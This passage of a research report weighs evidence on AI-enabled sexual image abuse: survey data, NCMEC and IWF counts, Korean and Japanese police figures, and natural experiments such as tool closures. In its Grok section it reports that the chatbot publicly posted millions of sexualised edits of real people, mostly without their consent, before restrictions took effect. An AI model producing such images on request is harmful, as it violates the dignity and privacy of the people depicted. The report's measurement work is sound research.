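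The most common targets in the three-country survey were current or former sexual partners. This fits the case of the former partner better than that of the pupil, as one would expect from a survey of adults. Among the 24 young offenders Thorn surveyed, by contrast, about a third had made a fake of someone under 18, and 30% had shared their fakes with other pupils at school.

The sex of the victims is harder to explain. In the three-country survey, 56% of those who had shared deepfakes had shared one of a man and 41% had shared one of a woman, but almost every other kind of evidence suggests that victims are mostly female. Nearly all the nudify websites that Gibson and colleagues audited specialised in women, 74% of the young offenders in Thorn's survey had made fakes of girls or women, and TU Ilmenau's *Non-consensual deepfake pornography* reports that 85.8% of the victims in 134 Reddit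 discussions were women.

Careless respondents who answered at random would lower the share of female victims towards half, but not below it. Some of the remaining cases with male victims may be men sharing fakes of their friends as a joke, and some may be extortion, since a fifth of those who had shared deepfakes said they did it for money.

The Australian survey of teenagers also points to extortion. EducationHQ's *AI has entered online child sexual victimisation space* reports that boys were significantly more likely than girls to be targets of AI, although girls suffered more image abuse overall. The head of the charity that supported the research links this to the sexual extortion of boys. If he is right, much of the AI abuse in the survey may come from organised offenders who have never met their victims. Surveys cannot distinguish these offenders from classmates unless they ask who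 the offender was.

### New offenders or existing ones

AI could increase abuse by enabling people who would otherwise not have abused anyone, or it could give people who already abuse others another method. If lack of skill held people back, opportunity theories predict that many users of the new tools will never have tried anything similar before.

The best evidence for recruitment comes from comparing methods in the three-country survey. It found that 3.2% of adults had offended with AI, and 1.4% had made, shared or threatened to share sexual images that someone had altered without it. Even if everyone in the second group had also used AI, at least 1.8% of adults had offended with AI but not with older kinds of fakes. So more than half of those who offended with AI were apparently new to fakes, even though photo editing had been around for decades. This assumes that people reported everything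 they had done, not just the latest image, and that wrong answers did not inflate one figure more than the other.

Someone who is new to fakes may already have committed other abuse, however. Umbach and Henry, who analysed offending in the ten-country survey, found that more than one adult in ten had taken, made, shared or threatened to share an intimate image without consent, by whatever means. Most of these people had offended in more than one way. Only 1.8% of adults had offended with deepfakes, few enough that all of them could already have been offending in other ways, but the totals do not show whether they were.

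The motives don't separate the two groups well. The most common reason that offenders in Umbach and Henry's study gave for image abuse in general was that they thought it was funny, and people give a similar reason for sharing deepfakes. A wish to experiment with the technology is a new motive, and it suggests that the tools attracted some people who were not looking for a way to hurt anyone. But a man who already shares real pictures of women may also be curious about new software.

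The offender's relationship to the victim suggests existing offenders more than new ones. In the ten-country survey, 22.6% of adults had been victims of some form of image abuse, and most of them said the offender was a current or former partner. Sexual deepfakes also target partners most often. A partner may already have real intimate pictures of the victim, so may not need a fake. AI matters more to someone who has no such pictures, as is usually the case for the pupil.

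Threats need even less technology. *Sextortion* (Henry, 2024) reports that 4.8% of adults in the ten-country survey had threatened to share an intimate image of someone. About 1.0% had made such a threat with a deepfake, so roughly four fifths of those who made threats had not used one. In the three-country survey, 0.3% of adults had threatened to share altered images that did not exist. Such a bluff takes no skill, though victims may find it more convincing if they know how easily anyone can make a fake.

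The surveys provide a little evidence about the tools themselves. In 2023, 0.6% of adults in the ten countries said they had made a deepfake of an ordinary person, and 0.5% said they had paid someone to make one. If these small figures are right, buying a fake was almost as common as making one, which suggests that many people could not or would not make their own. A year later, 70% of the young offenders in Thorn's survey had downloaded a tool from an app store. Some of them also named ordinary photo-editing software, so some of their fakes may not have depended on AI.

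Of the 24 people, 71% had heard about the tools through social media, although with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about half to 85%. Only a quarter had followed a link that somebody sent them. ISD traced only a small share of visits to nudify websites to social media, but that share includes repeat visits, so the two findings are compatible.

In the three-country survey, people who had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes outnumbered offenders by more than five to one, so easy-to-use tools have evidently not turned most viewers into offenders. The ratio does not measure how many people have a motive to abuse someone they know, because many viewers were probably interested only in celebrities.

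The Australian finding that AI was involved in a quarter of image cases also doesn't show whether AI increased the number of victims. Suppose 100 teenagers were victims and 25 of the cases involved AI. Without AI, there might have been 75 victims if none of those 25 would have been abused in another way, or 100 if all of them would have been. The share of cases involving AI is a quarter whichever of these is true.

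### What a future survey should ask

The surveys lack information on what offenders had done before they used AI. A future survey should ask everyone who admits to making a sexual deepfake: "Before you first used AI to do this, had you ever made, asked for, shared or threatened to share a sexual image of anyone without their permission?" It should also ask whether they had already harassed or threatened the person in the picture in some other way. People can remember what they did more reliably than they can guess what they would have done without the tool.

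An offender who answers no to both questions is new, but might have started even without AI. A 19-year-old who starts with a nudify tool might, ten years earlier, have started by passing round a real photograph. The survey should also ask every offender, including those who never used AI, in which year they first did anything of this kind. If AI only changes the method, about as many people should start each year as before, but more of them with a deepfake. If AI leads more people to offend, the number who start each year should rise.

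Such a survey would have to be large. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, 10,000 respondents would include only 70 real offenders who admitted it, so the estimated share of newcomers would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. False answers would cause a larger error. Suppose that 20% of the 70 were newcomers, and that the 149 people who had wrongly said yes answered the question about their past at random. The survey would put the share of newcomers at about 40%, twice the true figure. Researchers would need to screen out most of the people who wrongly said yes before asking about anyone's past.

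## What police, hotline and platform counts can and cannot show

Police, hotlines and technology companies count incidents that someone found or reported, so careless survey answers cannot inflate their figures. But an incident enters those figures only if someone notices it, reports it and puts it in the right category. The figures can therefore rise or fall because people notice, report or classify incidents differently, even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

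### From a picture to a statistic

Suppose the pupil makes a fake nude of a classmate. If he keeps it on his phone, nobody will count it. If he posts it in the group chat, she may not find out, and if she does, she has to decide whether to tell the police, a helpline or the platform. Whoever takes her report must recognise that software made the picture and record that, perhaps by ticking a box that did not exist a year earlier. These records are then added up and published as a total.

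The invented figures below show how the total can change when the abuse does not.

| Stage | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils make fakes | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Victims find out | 3,000 (30%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Victims report them | 300 (10%) | 600 (20%) |
| Staff record them as AI-made | 150 (50%) | 450 (75%) |

The published number triples, although pupils made as many fakes as before. It could also stay the same when pupils made twice as many fakes, if the fakes were so realistic that staff recognised only half the share they did before.

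### A large rise at the American centre

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. Its totals are counts of reports, not victims or offenders. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies sent more than 99% of the 21.3 million reports in 2025, and five companies sent over three quarters of them. The public sent about 170,000, including 5,700 directly from victims. The total therefore depends heavily on what a few companies look for.

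NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the number of reports connected with generative AI as 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. It also breaks down the 2025 figure:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's check of its AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Other companies' checks of training data | 12,000 |
| A user who made or possessed AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
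| A user who uploaded a file and asked for abuse material | 30,000 |
| A user who put an abuse file into an AI tool without a written request | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chats | 3,000 |
| AI involved in an unknown way | 133,000 |
| In none of the categories above (by subtraction) | about 70,000 |

Amazon's reports account for about three quarters of the growth between 2024 and 2025. The company had scanned pictures and videos from the public web for known abuse material before training its models on them. Even a correct match would show only that an old picture was on the web, not that anyone had used AI to abuse a child. Almost none of the matches were correct. Amazon (2026) told the US senator Charles Grassley in a letter that human reviewers had confirmed 4,376 of its 1,098,047 reports and that it had retracted the other 99.6%. Without the retracted reports, the total for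 2025 is about 400,000.

Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traces months of public confusion about AI-related reports to a single box on NCMEC's reporting form, labelled "Generative AI", which companies ticked for several different reasons. In July 2025 the New York Times gave a figure of 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-made images flooding the internet. The newspaper soon issued a correction saying the figure included attempts to make such images, but this was still wrong about most of the reports, as Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out. Amazon's explanation came out only in January 2026. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was working on a more detailed form but depends on what companies choose to enter.

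The figures also don't establish Pfefferkorn's conclusion that there was never a massive increase in AI-made abuse material. Excluding Amazon's, there were still 105,000 reports in the first half of 2025. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) gives 6,835 from all sources for the same period in 2024.

However, TechStory reports that OpenAI filed 75,027 of the 105,000 reports. These covered 74,559 pieces of content, up from 947 reports about 3,252 pieces in the same half of the previous year. The number of reports rose 79-fold but the number of pieces only 23-fold, because an average report used to cover three or four pieces and now covers one. More users or better detection could also explain some of the 23-fold rise. AI-related reports rose 71-fold overall, but only four- or fivefold if both companies are left out. The true increase in abuse could be larger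 or smaller than that, since some of OpenAI's users presumably did try to make abuse material.

Few of the 2025 reports are likely to concern anyone like the pupil. NCMEC counts 182,000 reports of people possessing AI-made abuse material, making it or trying to, but in 145,000 of them the user uploaded a file that was already abuse material. The pupil starts with an ordinary photograph, so he would probably be among the other 37,000, and only if a company reported him. An operator of a nudify tool has little reason to report its customers. A mainstream company that blocks a request and reports the user adds to the count, so better safeguards can make the problem look worse.

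NCMEC also reports more than 275 identified victims of AI-made abuse material since 2023. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life who had direct access to them. This is some evidence that offenders known to the victim are an important group, but NCMEC does not say what share of cases they account for, and investigators may find it easier to identify a victim whose abuser is someone they know. NCMEC also describes sextortion by strangers and fakes made by classmates, without saying how common each is.

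### Four trends from one hotline

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them removed. Its own analysts supply its figures, both by checking reports from the public and by searching for material themselves. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* contains enough information to calculate four different trends for the same year. (The 2024 figures in the last two rows come from subtraction.)

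| What IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing AI-made material | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| AI-made videos | 13 | 3,443 | up 265-fold |
| AI-made still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | down 34% |
| AI-made images and videos together | 7,007 | 8,029 | up 15% |

IWF's announcement of the results, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), gave the last of these as 14%, while the summary of IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) highlighted the 26,385% rise in videos. Analysts believe some offenders moved from still images to video after developers released open video models. IWF also cautions that its totals depend on where its analysts look. None of the four units is a person, and one offender may make hundreds of pictures of the same child.

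*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF found 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (IWF had earlier reported 4,586). But 2025 was a low year for still images, and the half-year figure is below the total for 2024.

AI-made images are becoming harder to identify as they improve. IWF's analysts record material as AI-made only when its source or metadata indicates this, though *‘Infinite violations’* (Desmarais, 2026) says they also rely on visible mistakes and on what victims tell them. As those mistakes disappear, analysts will mistake more AI-made images for photographs. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* counted 449,298 criminal images in 2025, 1% of which were recorded as AI-made. If analysts recognised only half of the AI-made images, the true share was 2%.

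IWF's figures also reflect committed offenders more than school pupils. Its analysts cannot access encrypted or paywalled spaces, so they are unlikely to see a school's group chat. Many of the images they do see come from people using powerful hardware and methods that can take months to master.

### What young victims report

The best count of victims' own complaints comes from Report Remove, a helpline that IWF runs with the British counselling service Childline. Anyone under 18 in the UK can use it to report a nude or sexual image of themselves. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 397 reports in 2025 that included a picture the child believed was faked, of which 221 contained images illegal under UK law. In the first half of 2026 there were 420 such reports, of which 268 contained illegal images. Children could not mark a picture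 as faked before 2025, so there are no earlier figures for comparison.

Part of this rise may come from more children using the helpline. According to IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*, 21% of all reports in 2025 involved faked pictures, which implies a total of about 1,900 reports. If the helpline received 2,000 reports in the first half of 2026, the share of fakes did not change, but if it received only 1,400, the share rose to 30%. A total of 2,000 is quite possible, because IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* shows that sextortion reports had also passed their 2025 total.

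Boys made 95% of the sextortion reports. An organised group may have threatened some of them with a faked picture, in which case they could appear in both counts. The figures for fakes do not separate these cases from those where a classmate made the picture. IWF could partly separate them by publishing how many children with faked pictures had received a demand for money, and how many knew who made the picture.

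### Police figures from South Korea

South Korean police publish counts of reports, solved cases and suspects, and their figures include adult victims. In August 2024, it emerged that members of Telegram chat rooms were sharing sexual deepfakes of people they knew, and police began a crackdown on 28 August. Earlier in the year, police had received about 1.85 reports of deepfake sex crimes per day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*. The Korea Times (2024) reported an average of 17.57 per day in the second week of September and 2.86 by late October.

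The publicity probably led victims to report fakes that were already circulating, since people are unlikely to have made nine times as many fakes within weeks and then almost stopped. Fear of arrest may also explain some of the fall.

Newspapers can also introduce errors. The Asia Business Daily gives 649 cases for January to November 2024, although police had already received 964 reports by 25 October. The rate after the crackdown began was 6.98 a day, which would add up to 649 in about three months, so the figure probably covers only that period. Police then recorded 1,553 deepfake cases between November 2024 and October 2025, according to The Korea Herald. This looks like a rise of 139% when compared with 649, but it is a rise of 32% when compared with the daily rate up to 25 October 2024.

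Even the 32% rise may reflect a change in what counts as an offence. After the scandal, South Korea also criminalised possessing or viewing sexual deepfakes, so the later figure can include people who never made or shared one. According to The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025), South Korea's definition of deepfake crime was already broader than most.

The newest police figures cover all online sexual violence. 이데일리's *‘아동성착취물 2000개’ 가지고 있던 20대男 검거* (2026) reports 3,267 solved cases and 3,430 suspects between 17 November 2025 and 31 October 2026, compared with 3,411 cases and 3,557 suspects a year earlier. Police solved just under 9.4 cases a day in both periods, and the total fell by 4% because the later period was shorter. Police also increased undercover investigations by 246%, according to 장's *성착취물 유포·시청 등 1506명 검거…위장수사 246% 늘었다* (2026), so the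 steady rate of solved cases does not prove that the number of offences was steady.

The news aggregator ThreatCluster's *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown* reports 419 suspects for deepfakes alone from January to July 2026, or about 60 a month. The average was 52 a month in the first 11 months of 2024.

#### Classmates and sellers

The suspects' ages roughly indicate how many offenders resemble the pupil. Teenagers made up 81% of deepfake suspects between January and November 2024, with children under 14 alone accounting for 16%. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) quotes a police team leader saying many young suspects treated the fakes as entertainment to share with friends. In one recent case, police accused a high school student of making and distributing fakes of three female classmates, according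 to The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content*.

But teenagers can also be sellers. The Korea Times (2024) reported that police had caught 387 suspects by late September 2024, including two teenagers arrested for selling deepfakes on Telegram and 24 people under investigation for buying from them. These 26 are about 7% of the suspects. The figures do not include suspects' relationships to their victims, so they cannot show how many were classmates or former partners.

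Police may also catch classmates more easily than strangers. Foreign platforms answered only 58% of police requests for data, so a stranger who uses a foreign service may never be identified. When the offender is a classmate, the girl may be able to work out which boys had the photograph. Police counts would then make offenders look younger, and more often known to their victims, than they are. The share of teenagers among deepfake suspects later fell to nearly 62%. Fewer teenagers may have been offending, or the law against possession and viewing may have added more adults to the count.

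Teenagers were already the largest group of suspects before today's tools. The Korea Times' *Police arrest 94 suspects over deepfake crimes in 5 months* (2021) reports that they made up about 70% of suspects. Those 94 arrests average 19 suspects a month, and the 2024 figure of 52 a month is not quite three times that. Yoon (2025), in *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double*, reports a tenfold rise, from 52 cases in 2022 to 548 in 2024. Part of the difference may come from counting cases rather than suspects, but 2022 also seems to have been an unusually low starting point.

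Japanese police break down victims by school level. Jiji Press' *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* reports 123 cases in the first half of 2026, up from 60 a year earlier. Of the victims, 79 were in junior high school and 38 in high school. These figures would be consistent with classmates being responsible, but strangers target teenagers too.

### Adjusting the counts

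The simplest improvement is to keep the definition constant. South Korean police could publish a series that includes only making and sharing deepfakes, and NCMEC could leave out training data in every year. Legal changes affect the counts just as much. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) shows online platforms' reports of child sex trafficking rising from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, and attributes the rise to a law that required companies to report it. The increase in reports therefore doesn't show that trafficking itself rose twelvefold.

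Researchers can also divide the number of AI cases by the number of similar cases that did not involve AI. If victims become more willing to report abuse, both numbers should rise and the ratio should stay about the same. In South Korea, sex crimes by teenagers that involved illegal filming nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024. If that increase came entirely from better reporting, and deepfake reporting improved equally, the tenfold rise in deepfake cases would shrink to about fivefold.

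Displacement can distort such a ratio. Suppose there are 100 AI cases and 400 others one year, and the next year 50 of the other offenders switch to AI. There are then 150 AI cases and 350 others, so the ratio has risen by 71%, but the total is still 500. Researchers should publish the total as well as the ratio.

A repeated survey can show whether reporting has changed. If a helpline's reports double from 400 to 800 while surveys estimate 20,000 victims in both years, the share of victims who report has doubled from 2% to 4%. If the surveys estimate 40,000 victims in the second year, the share is unchanged and the abuse has doubled. The surveys must cover the same periods as the helpline's figures and be comparable with each other. So far, surveys of deepfakes are not comparable with each other.

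#### Estimating the cases nobody recorded

Capture-recapture estimates how many cases are missing from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For victims, the calculation is

*estimated total = victims on the first list × victims on the second list ÷ victims on both*

Suppose police list 400 victims, a helpline lists 300, and 60 are on both lists. The estimated total is 400 × 300 ÷ 60, or 2,000 victims. The lists contain 640 different people, so about 1,360 victims are on neither.

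The method assumes that being on one list does not affect a victim's chance of being on the other. If the helpline advises victims to go to the police, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. With 100 people on both lists, for example, the estimate falls to 1,200. If victims call the helpline because they don't want to involve the police, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. A third list, perhaps from schools, would help researchers detect such links.

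The lists must also cover the same population and period, and researchers must be able to match people correctly. NCMEC's Take It Down service, which helps people remove sexual images taken of them before they were 18, received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025, but its users are anonymous. Researchers could compare the digital fingerprints it assigns to pictures, but they would be counting pictures instead of victims. If they failed to recognise edited copies of the same picture, they would find too few matches and overestimate the total.

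The basic calculation also assumes that at least one of the lists is equally likely to include every victim. A girl whose classmate keeps a fake of her on his phone has almost no chance of appearing on either list, because she doesn't know it exists. Capture-recapture could therefore estimate how many victims know about the abuse and did not report it, but not how many pictures pupils make and never share.

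## What changes when a tool appears or is withdrawn

Researchers can learn more about cause from surveys and counts when something changes suddenly, such as the launch or closure of a tool. Such a change is a natural experiment if it was made for reasons other than research and lets researchers compare otherwise similar periods or groups.

Suppose a country shuts down a nudify tool. Weekly reports of fakes to its helpline had reached 100 and were rising by two a week, but ten weeks after the closure they are down to 90. In an interrupted time series analysis, researchers extend the earlier trend, which would have reached 120 by then, and attribute the gap of 30 to the closure. This assumes that the trend would have continued if the tool had stayed open. A school holiday would break that assumption, because pupils might make fewer fakes or have nobody to tell about them.

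Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group. Suppose the tool stayed open in a neighbouring country, where weekly reports rose from 80 to 95 over the same ten weeks. If reports in the first country had also risen by 15, they would have gone from 100 to 115. They fell to 90 instead, so the estimated effect of the closure is 25 fewer reports a week. This assumes that reports in both countries would have changed by the same amount without the closure. A holiday that affects both countries equally doesn't bias the estimate, but a holiday in only the first country still can.

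### ChatGPT and the problem of a single start date

*Unintentional Consequences* (2025) uses an interrupted time series to test whether the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 increased cybercrime. Its subject is not interpersonal abuse, but anyone who dates a rise in abuse to the launch of an AI tool faces the same difficulties. The model is

*reports in a week = starting level + trend × weeks since the start + jump after the release + change in trend × weeks since the release + error*

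The researchers fitted it to two public databases. AbuseIPDB collects reports of IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) that people suspect of hacking or spam. Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams.

| | Malicious IP addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
| Total reports | 464 million | 281,115 |
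| Weekly trend before the release | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump at the release (95% interval) | 1.12 million (0.63 to 1.61 million) | 722 (416 to 1,028) |
| Change in the weekly trend afterwards | −16,670 | +10.2 |

Weekly reports jumped by about 24% for IP addresses and 76% for scams, relative to the level that the earlier trend predicted for the end of November 2022.

The estimated weekly decline in IP reports after the jump adds up to about 800,000 over the 48 weeks to the end of October 2023, leaving only 320,000 of the original 1.12 million. The paper nevertheless calls the decline trivial next to the jump. The estimated decline could be due to chance, so the effect may have lasted or mostly disappeared.

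The bigger problem is that ChatGPT was released everywhere at once, which left no comparison group without it. Its estimated effect therefore includes the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks earlier, and the news could have led more people to report scams or given scammers a new story to tell. The rise in scam reports remained after the researchers adjusted for the price of Bitcoin, but that price does not capture all the effects of a scandal. The total for IP addresses could also rise without any new attacks if a few large networks connected their security systems to AbuseIPDB.

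The sudden jump is also suspicious, because criminals would need time to hear about a chatbot and find a use for it, which would probably produce a gradual rise. A change in reporting would explain it at least as well. The researchers could have tested this by rerunning the model with false release dates, such as 1 June 2022, and checking whether jumps appeared there too. A tool that reached different countries in different months would provide a much better test.

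### Grok and the surge of January 2026

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the mainstream assistant that people used to make sexualised pictures in January 2026. xAI also owns the social network X. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) describes a new feature that let users alter pictures on X. A user could reply to a woman's post, mention Grok and ask it to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European research group AI Forensics, such requests grew more common during December 2025.

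Grok simplified more steps of the offence than an ordinary nudify tool does. The pupil in the earlier crime script has to find a photograph, make the fake and then share it. On X, the victim had already posted the photograph, and her followers could see the result.

On 31 December Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) uses counts from a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many.

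#### How many of the images were sexual

Several groups estimated how many of these images were sexual. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to classify part of the output and checked some results by hand. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected images for AI Forensics without filtering by content. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) took a random sample, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its results. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports a 24-hour count by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. Indicator gives an estimate from Copyleaks, an AI-detection company.

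| Who estimated | Dates | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Copyleaks | 31 December | One stream of images | About one non-consensual sexual image a minute |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 at random from 4.6 million | 65% sexualised, or about 3.0 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
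| Oh | 5–6 January | 24 hours of output | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour |

The estimates of 1.8 million and 3.0 million use different definitions. CCDH included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Sampling error does not explain the gap, because a random sample of 20,000 would put CCDH's total within about 30,000 of the true figure if its classifications were right. Copyleaks' figure is far lower than Oh's, which works out at more than 100 images a minute, but Copyleaks looked at only one stream on the first day of the surge and called its estimate conservative.

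None of these totals is a count of synthetic intimate imagery, because many of the pictures showed bikinis rather than nudity and the classifiers could not tell whether the person shown had consented. Most of the people shown probably had not, since Bouchaud found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all to someone else's post.

The number of offenders is also much smaller than the number of images. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from 8,500 users, or about 2.4 each. At that rate, about 770,000 users would have made the 1.8 million images of women. The true number is probably lower, because a sample includes only some of each user's images. *Grok’d*, the Centre for Information Resilience's analysis of one hour of requests on 7 January, also found that a few prolific accounts made a substantial share of the requests. The centre searched by keyword, so its sample is not representative.

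#### What the restrictions did

X restricted Grok in stages, while other governments and regulators intervened separately.

| Date in January 2026 | Change | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 | X limited Grok's image making on X to paying subscribers | Subscribers could continue, as could users of Grok's own app and website |
| 12 | Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok | Use in other countries |
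| 14 or 15 | X announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers too | Use of Grok's own app and website |

The Independent dates the first of these changes to 9 January and the last to 14 January, though other accounts differ by a day on each. DW quotes X's announcement that it would also stop users from generating such images of real people in places where the images were illegal.

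Conger and colleagues report that limiting Grok's image feature on X to subscribers significantly reduced the number of images. Before the change, verified users made 22% of Grok's images on X, according to AI Forensics, and afterwards they made virtually all of them. If these users kept making as many images as before and nobody subscribed just to keep using the feature, the total would have fallen by 78%.

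The share of pictures showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January, according to AI Forensics. X had therefore probably tightened Grok's safeguards shortly before announcing the change. If the total number of pictures did fall by 78% and this share fell from 53% to 10%, X had about 96% fewer pictures of people in minimal attire each day.

The restrictions were much less effective against some offenders. One targeted woman told Fortune (2026) that many of the accounts responsible were already paying. Matthews (2026) reports that journalists could still undress people in pictures on 15 January, and that Bouchaud could still generate realistic nudity on Grok's separate website. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues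 Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described an investigation that found such material still online. The 96% figure covers only what Grok posted publicly on X, so a user who moved to the website would appear to have stopped.

#### What the surge reveals about ease of use

The 14-fold increase is measured against the nine days before Musk's post, when people were already asking Grok to undress women. The main change on 31 December was that far more people heard about the feature and saw others using it, so the increase does not show the effect of making abuse easy. X's head of product said that the first days of January brought the highest engagement in the company's history.

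Ease still mattered. If Musk had publicized a method that takes weeks to learn, such as editing pictures by hand, people could not have made millions of pictures in nine days. The surge suggests that ease and publicity multiply each other's effects, but it does not show how much either would have done alone.

The fall afterwards is equally hard to interpret. An interrupted time series would have to project the trend of early January, but output was unlikely to keep rising at that rate. Novelty wears off, so some of the fall would have happened without any restriction. The fall is consistent with the opportunity theories' prediction that a small fee would deter many newcomers. But paying also gives a company the user's billing details, as CIR points out, so some people may have stopped because they feared being identified.

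Oh's count suggests that most of Grok's users did not switch from the best-known undressing sites. The other five leading websites averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. Even if each had lost another 79 an hour to Grok, the total would be 395, or about 6% of Grok's 6,700. However, the comparison leaves out people who use nudify tools privately, and many of Grok's users may previously have insulted women in words.

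X could use its own records to test whether people went back to written abuse after losing the feature. Non-subscribers lost it on 8 or 9 January, while subscribers kept it for several more days. If abusive written replies over those days rose by 10% among non-subscribers and 2% among subscribers, the difference of eight percentage points would suggest that some people had gone back to written abuse. Comparing Malaysia and Indonesia with their neighbours would be harder, because X restricted Grok everywhere two or three days after those two countries blocked it.

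The surge is also imperfect evidence about offenders who know their victims. Only 6% of the images Bouchaud studied showed recognisable public figures, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. But anyone on X can reply to a stranger, and none of the estimates separates offenders who were strangers from those who were classmates or former partners.

### Working out displacement

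To measure what a restriction prevents, researchers have to count abuse with other tools as well as with the restricted one. Suppose people make 1,000 fakes a week with one tool and 2,000 with all the others. After a restriction, the first figure falls by 700 and the second rises by 200. Then

*share displaced = rise elsewhere ÷ fall in the restricted tool = 200 ÷ 700 ≈ 29%*

and the restriction prevents 700 − 200 = 500 fakes a week, if nothing moved out of sight.

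That condition is hard to meet. If another 150 fakes a week moved to software on people's own computers, 350 of the 700 were displaced, or 50%, and the restriction prevented only 350. If 500 had moved there, the restriction would have prevented none. Growth that would have happened anyway in the other tools makes displacement look larger than it was. If their use would have risen by 80 a week without the restriction, only 120 of the 200 came from the restricted tool, so displacement was 17% and the restriction prevented 580. Researchers therefore need a comparison group for the other tools as well.

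The calculation also counts only fakes, so a former partner who switched to threats would look like a success.

### The closure of a large deepfake site

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* is the best attempt to measure what happens after a closure. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after a company it depended on withdrew its services. The two events were too close together for their effects to be separated, so the researchers treated them as one.

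They used the synthetic control method to compare activity on three other sites before and after. For each section devoted to fakes, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site into a weighted average that had followed a similar path since November 2024. The estimated effect is the difference in activity between the section and this average after April. The method assumes that the two would have kept following similar paths if neither event had happened.

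| Site | What the researchers counted | Average weekly difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board | Posts in the requests section | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Site A | Posts of fakes | +737 | 0.037 |
| Site A | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Site B | Posts labelled AI-generated | +103 | 0.020 |
| Site B | Posts labelled fakes | +17 | 0.535 |
| Site B | Posts labelled celebrities | −65 | 0.167 |

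The researchers calculated the p-values by treating each comparison section in turn as if it were the affected one, then checking whether the section that was actually affected stood out from them. The message board had so few usable comparison sections that its p-value could not have been lower than 0.100.

The researchers conclude that activity moved between sites and did not fall overall. The results make a general collapse in sexual deepfakes very unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that the closure and the bill caused the increases. Interest in AI was growing anyway, and the ordinary pornographic sections used for comparison would not share that growth. Site A began to diverge in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. The researchers suggest that users were anticipating the new law or reacting to a British enforcement deadline, but growing interest in AI would produce the same pattern.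 Site B had only recently introduced its AI label, so some of the rise may reflect people starting to use it, and AI-generated pictures need not show real people. Posts labelled as fakes, which do imitate real people, hardly changed relative to the comparison. The message board was also offline from 14 to 25 April, which disrupted the trend just before the vote.

The size of the increase on the message board is another reason for doubt. An extra 3,294 posts a week adds up to about 76,000 over the 23 weeks after the vote. An earlier study counted fewer than 49,000 posts on MrDeepfakes in total. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the board's posts include text replies, but people moving from the closed site could hardly account for all of the increase.

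Calculating a displacement rate also requires an estimate of how much activity MrDeepfakes would have had if it had stayed open. Without that estimate, the researchers cannot say whether the closure prevented any abuse. Their sample is also better suited to studying habitual makers of fakes than the pupil, who may never have visited such a site and would not notice that one had closed.

### Removing apps and advertisements

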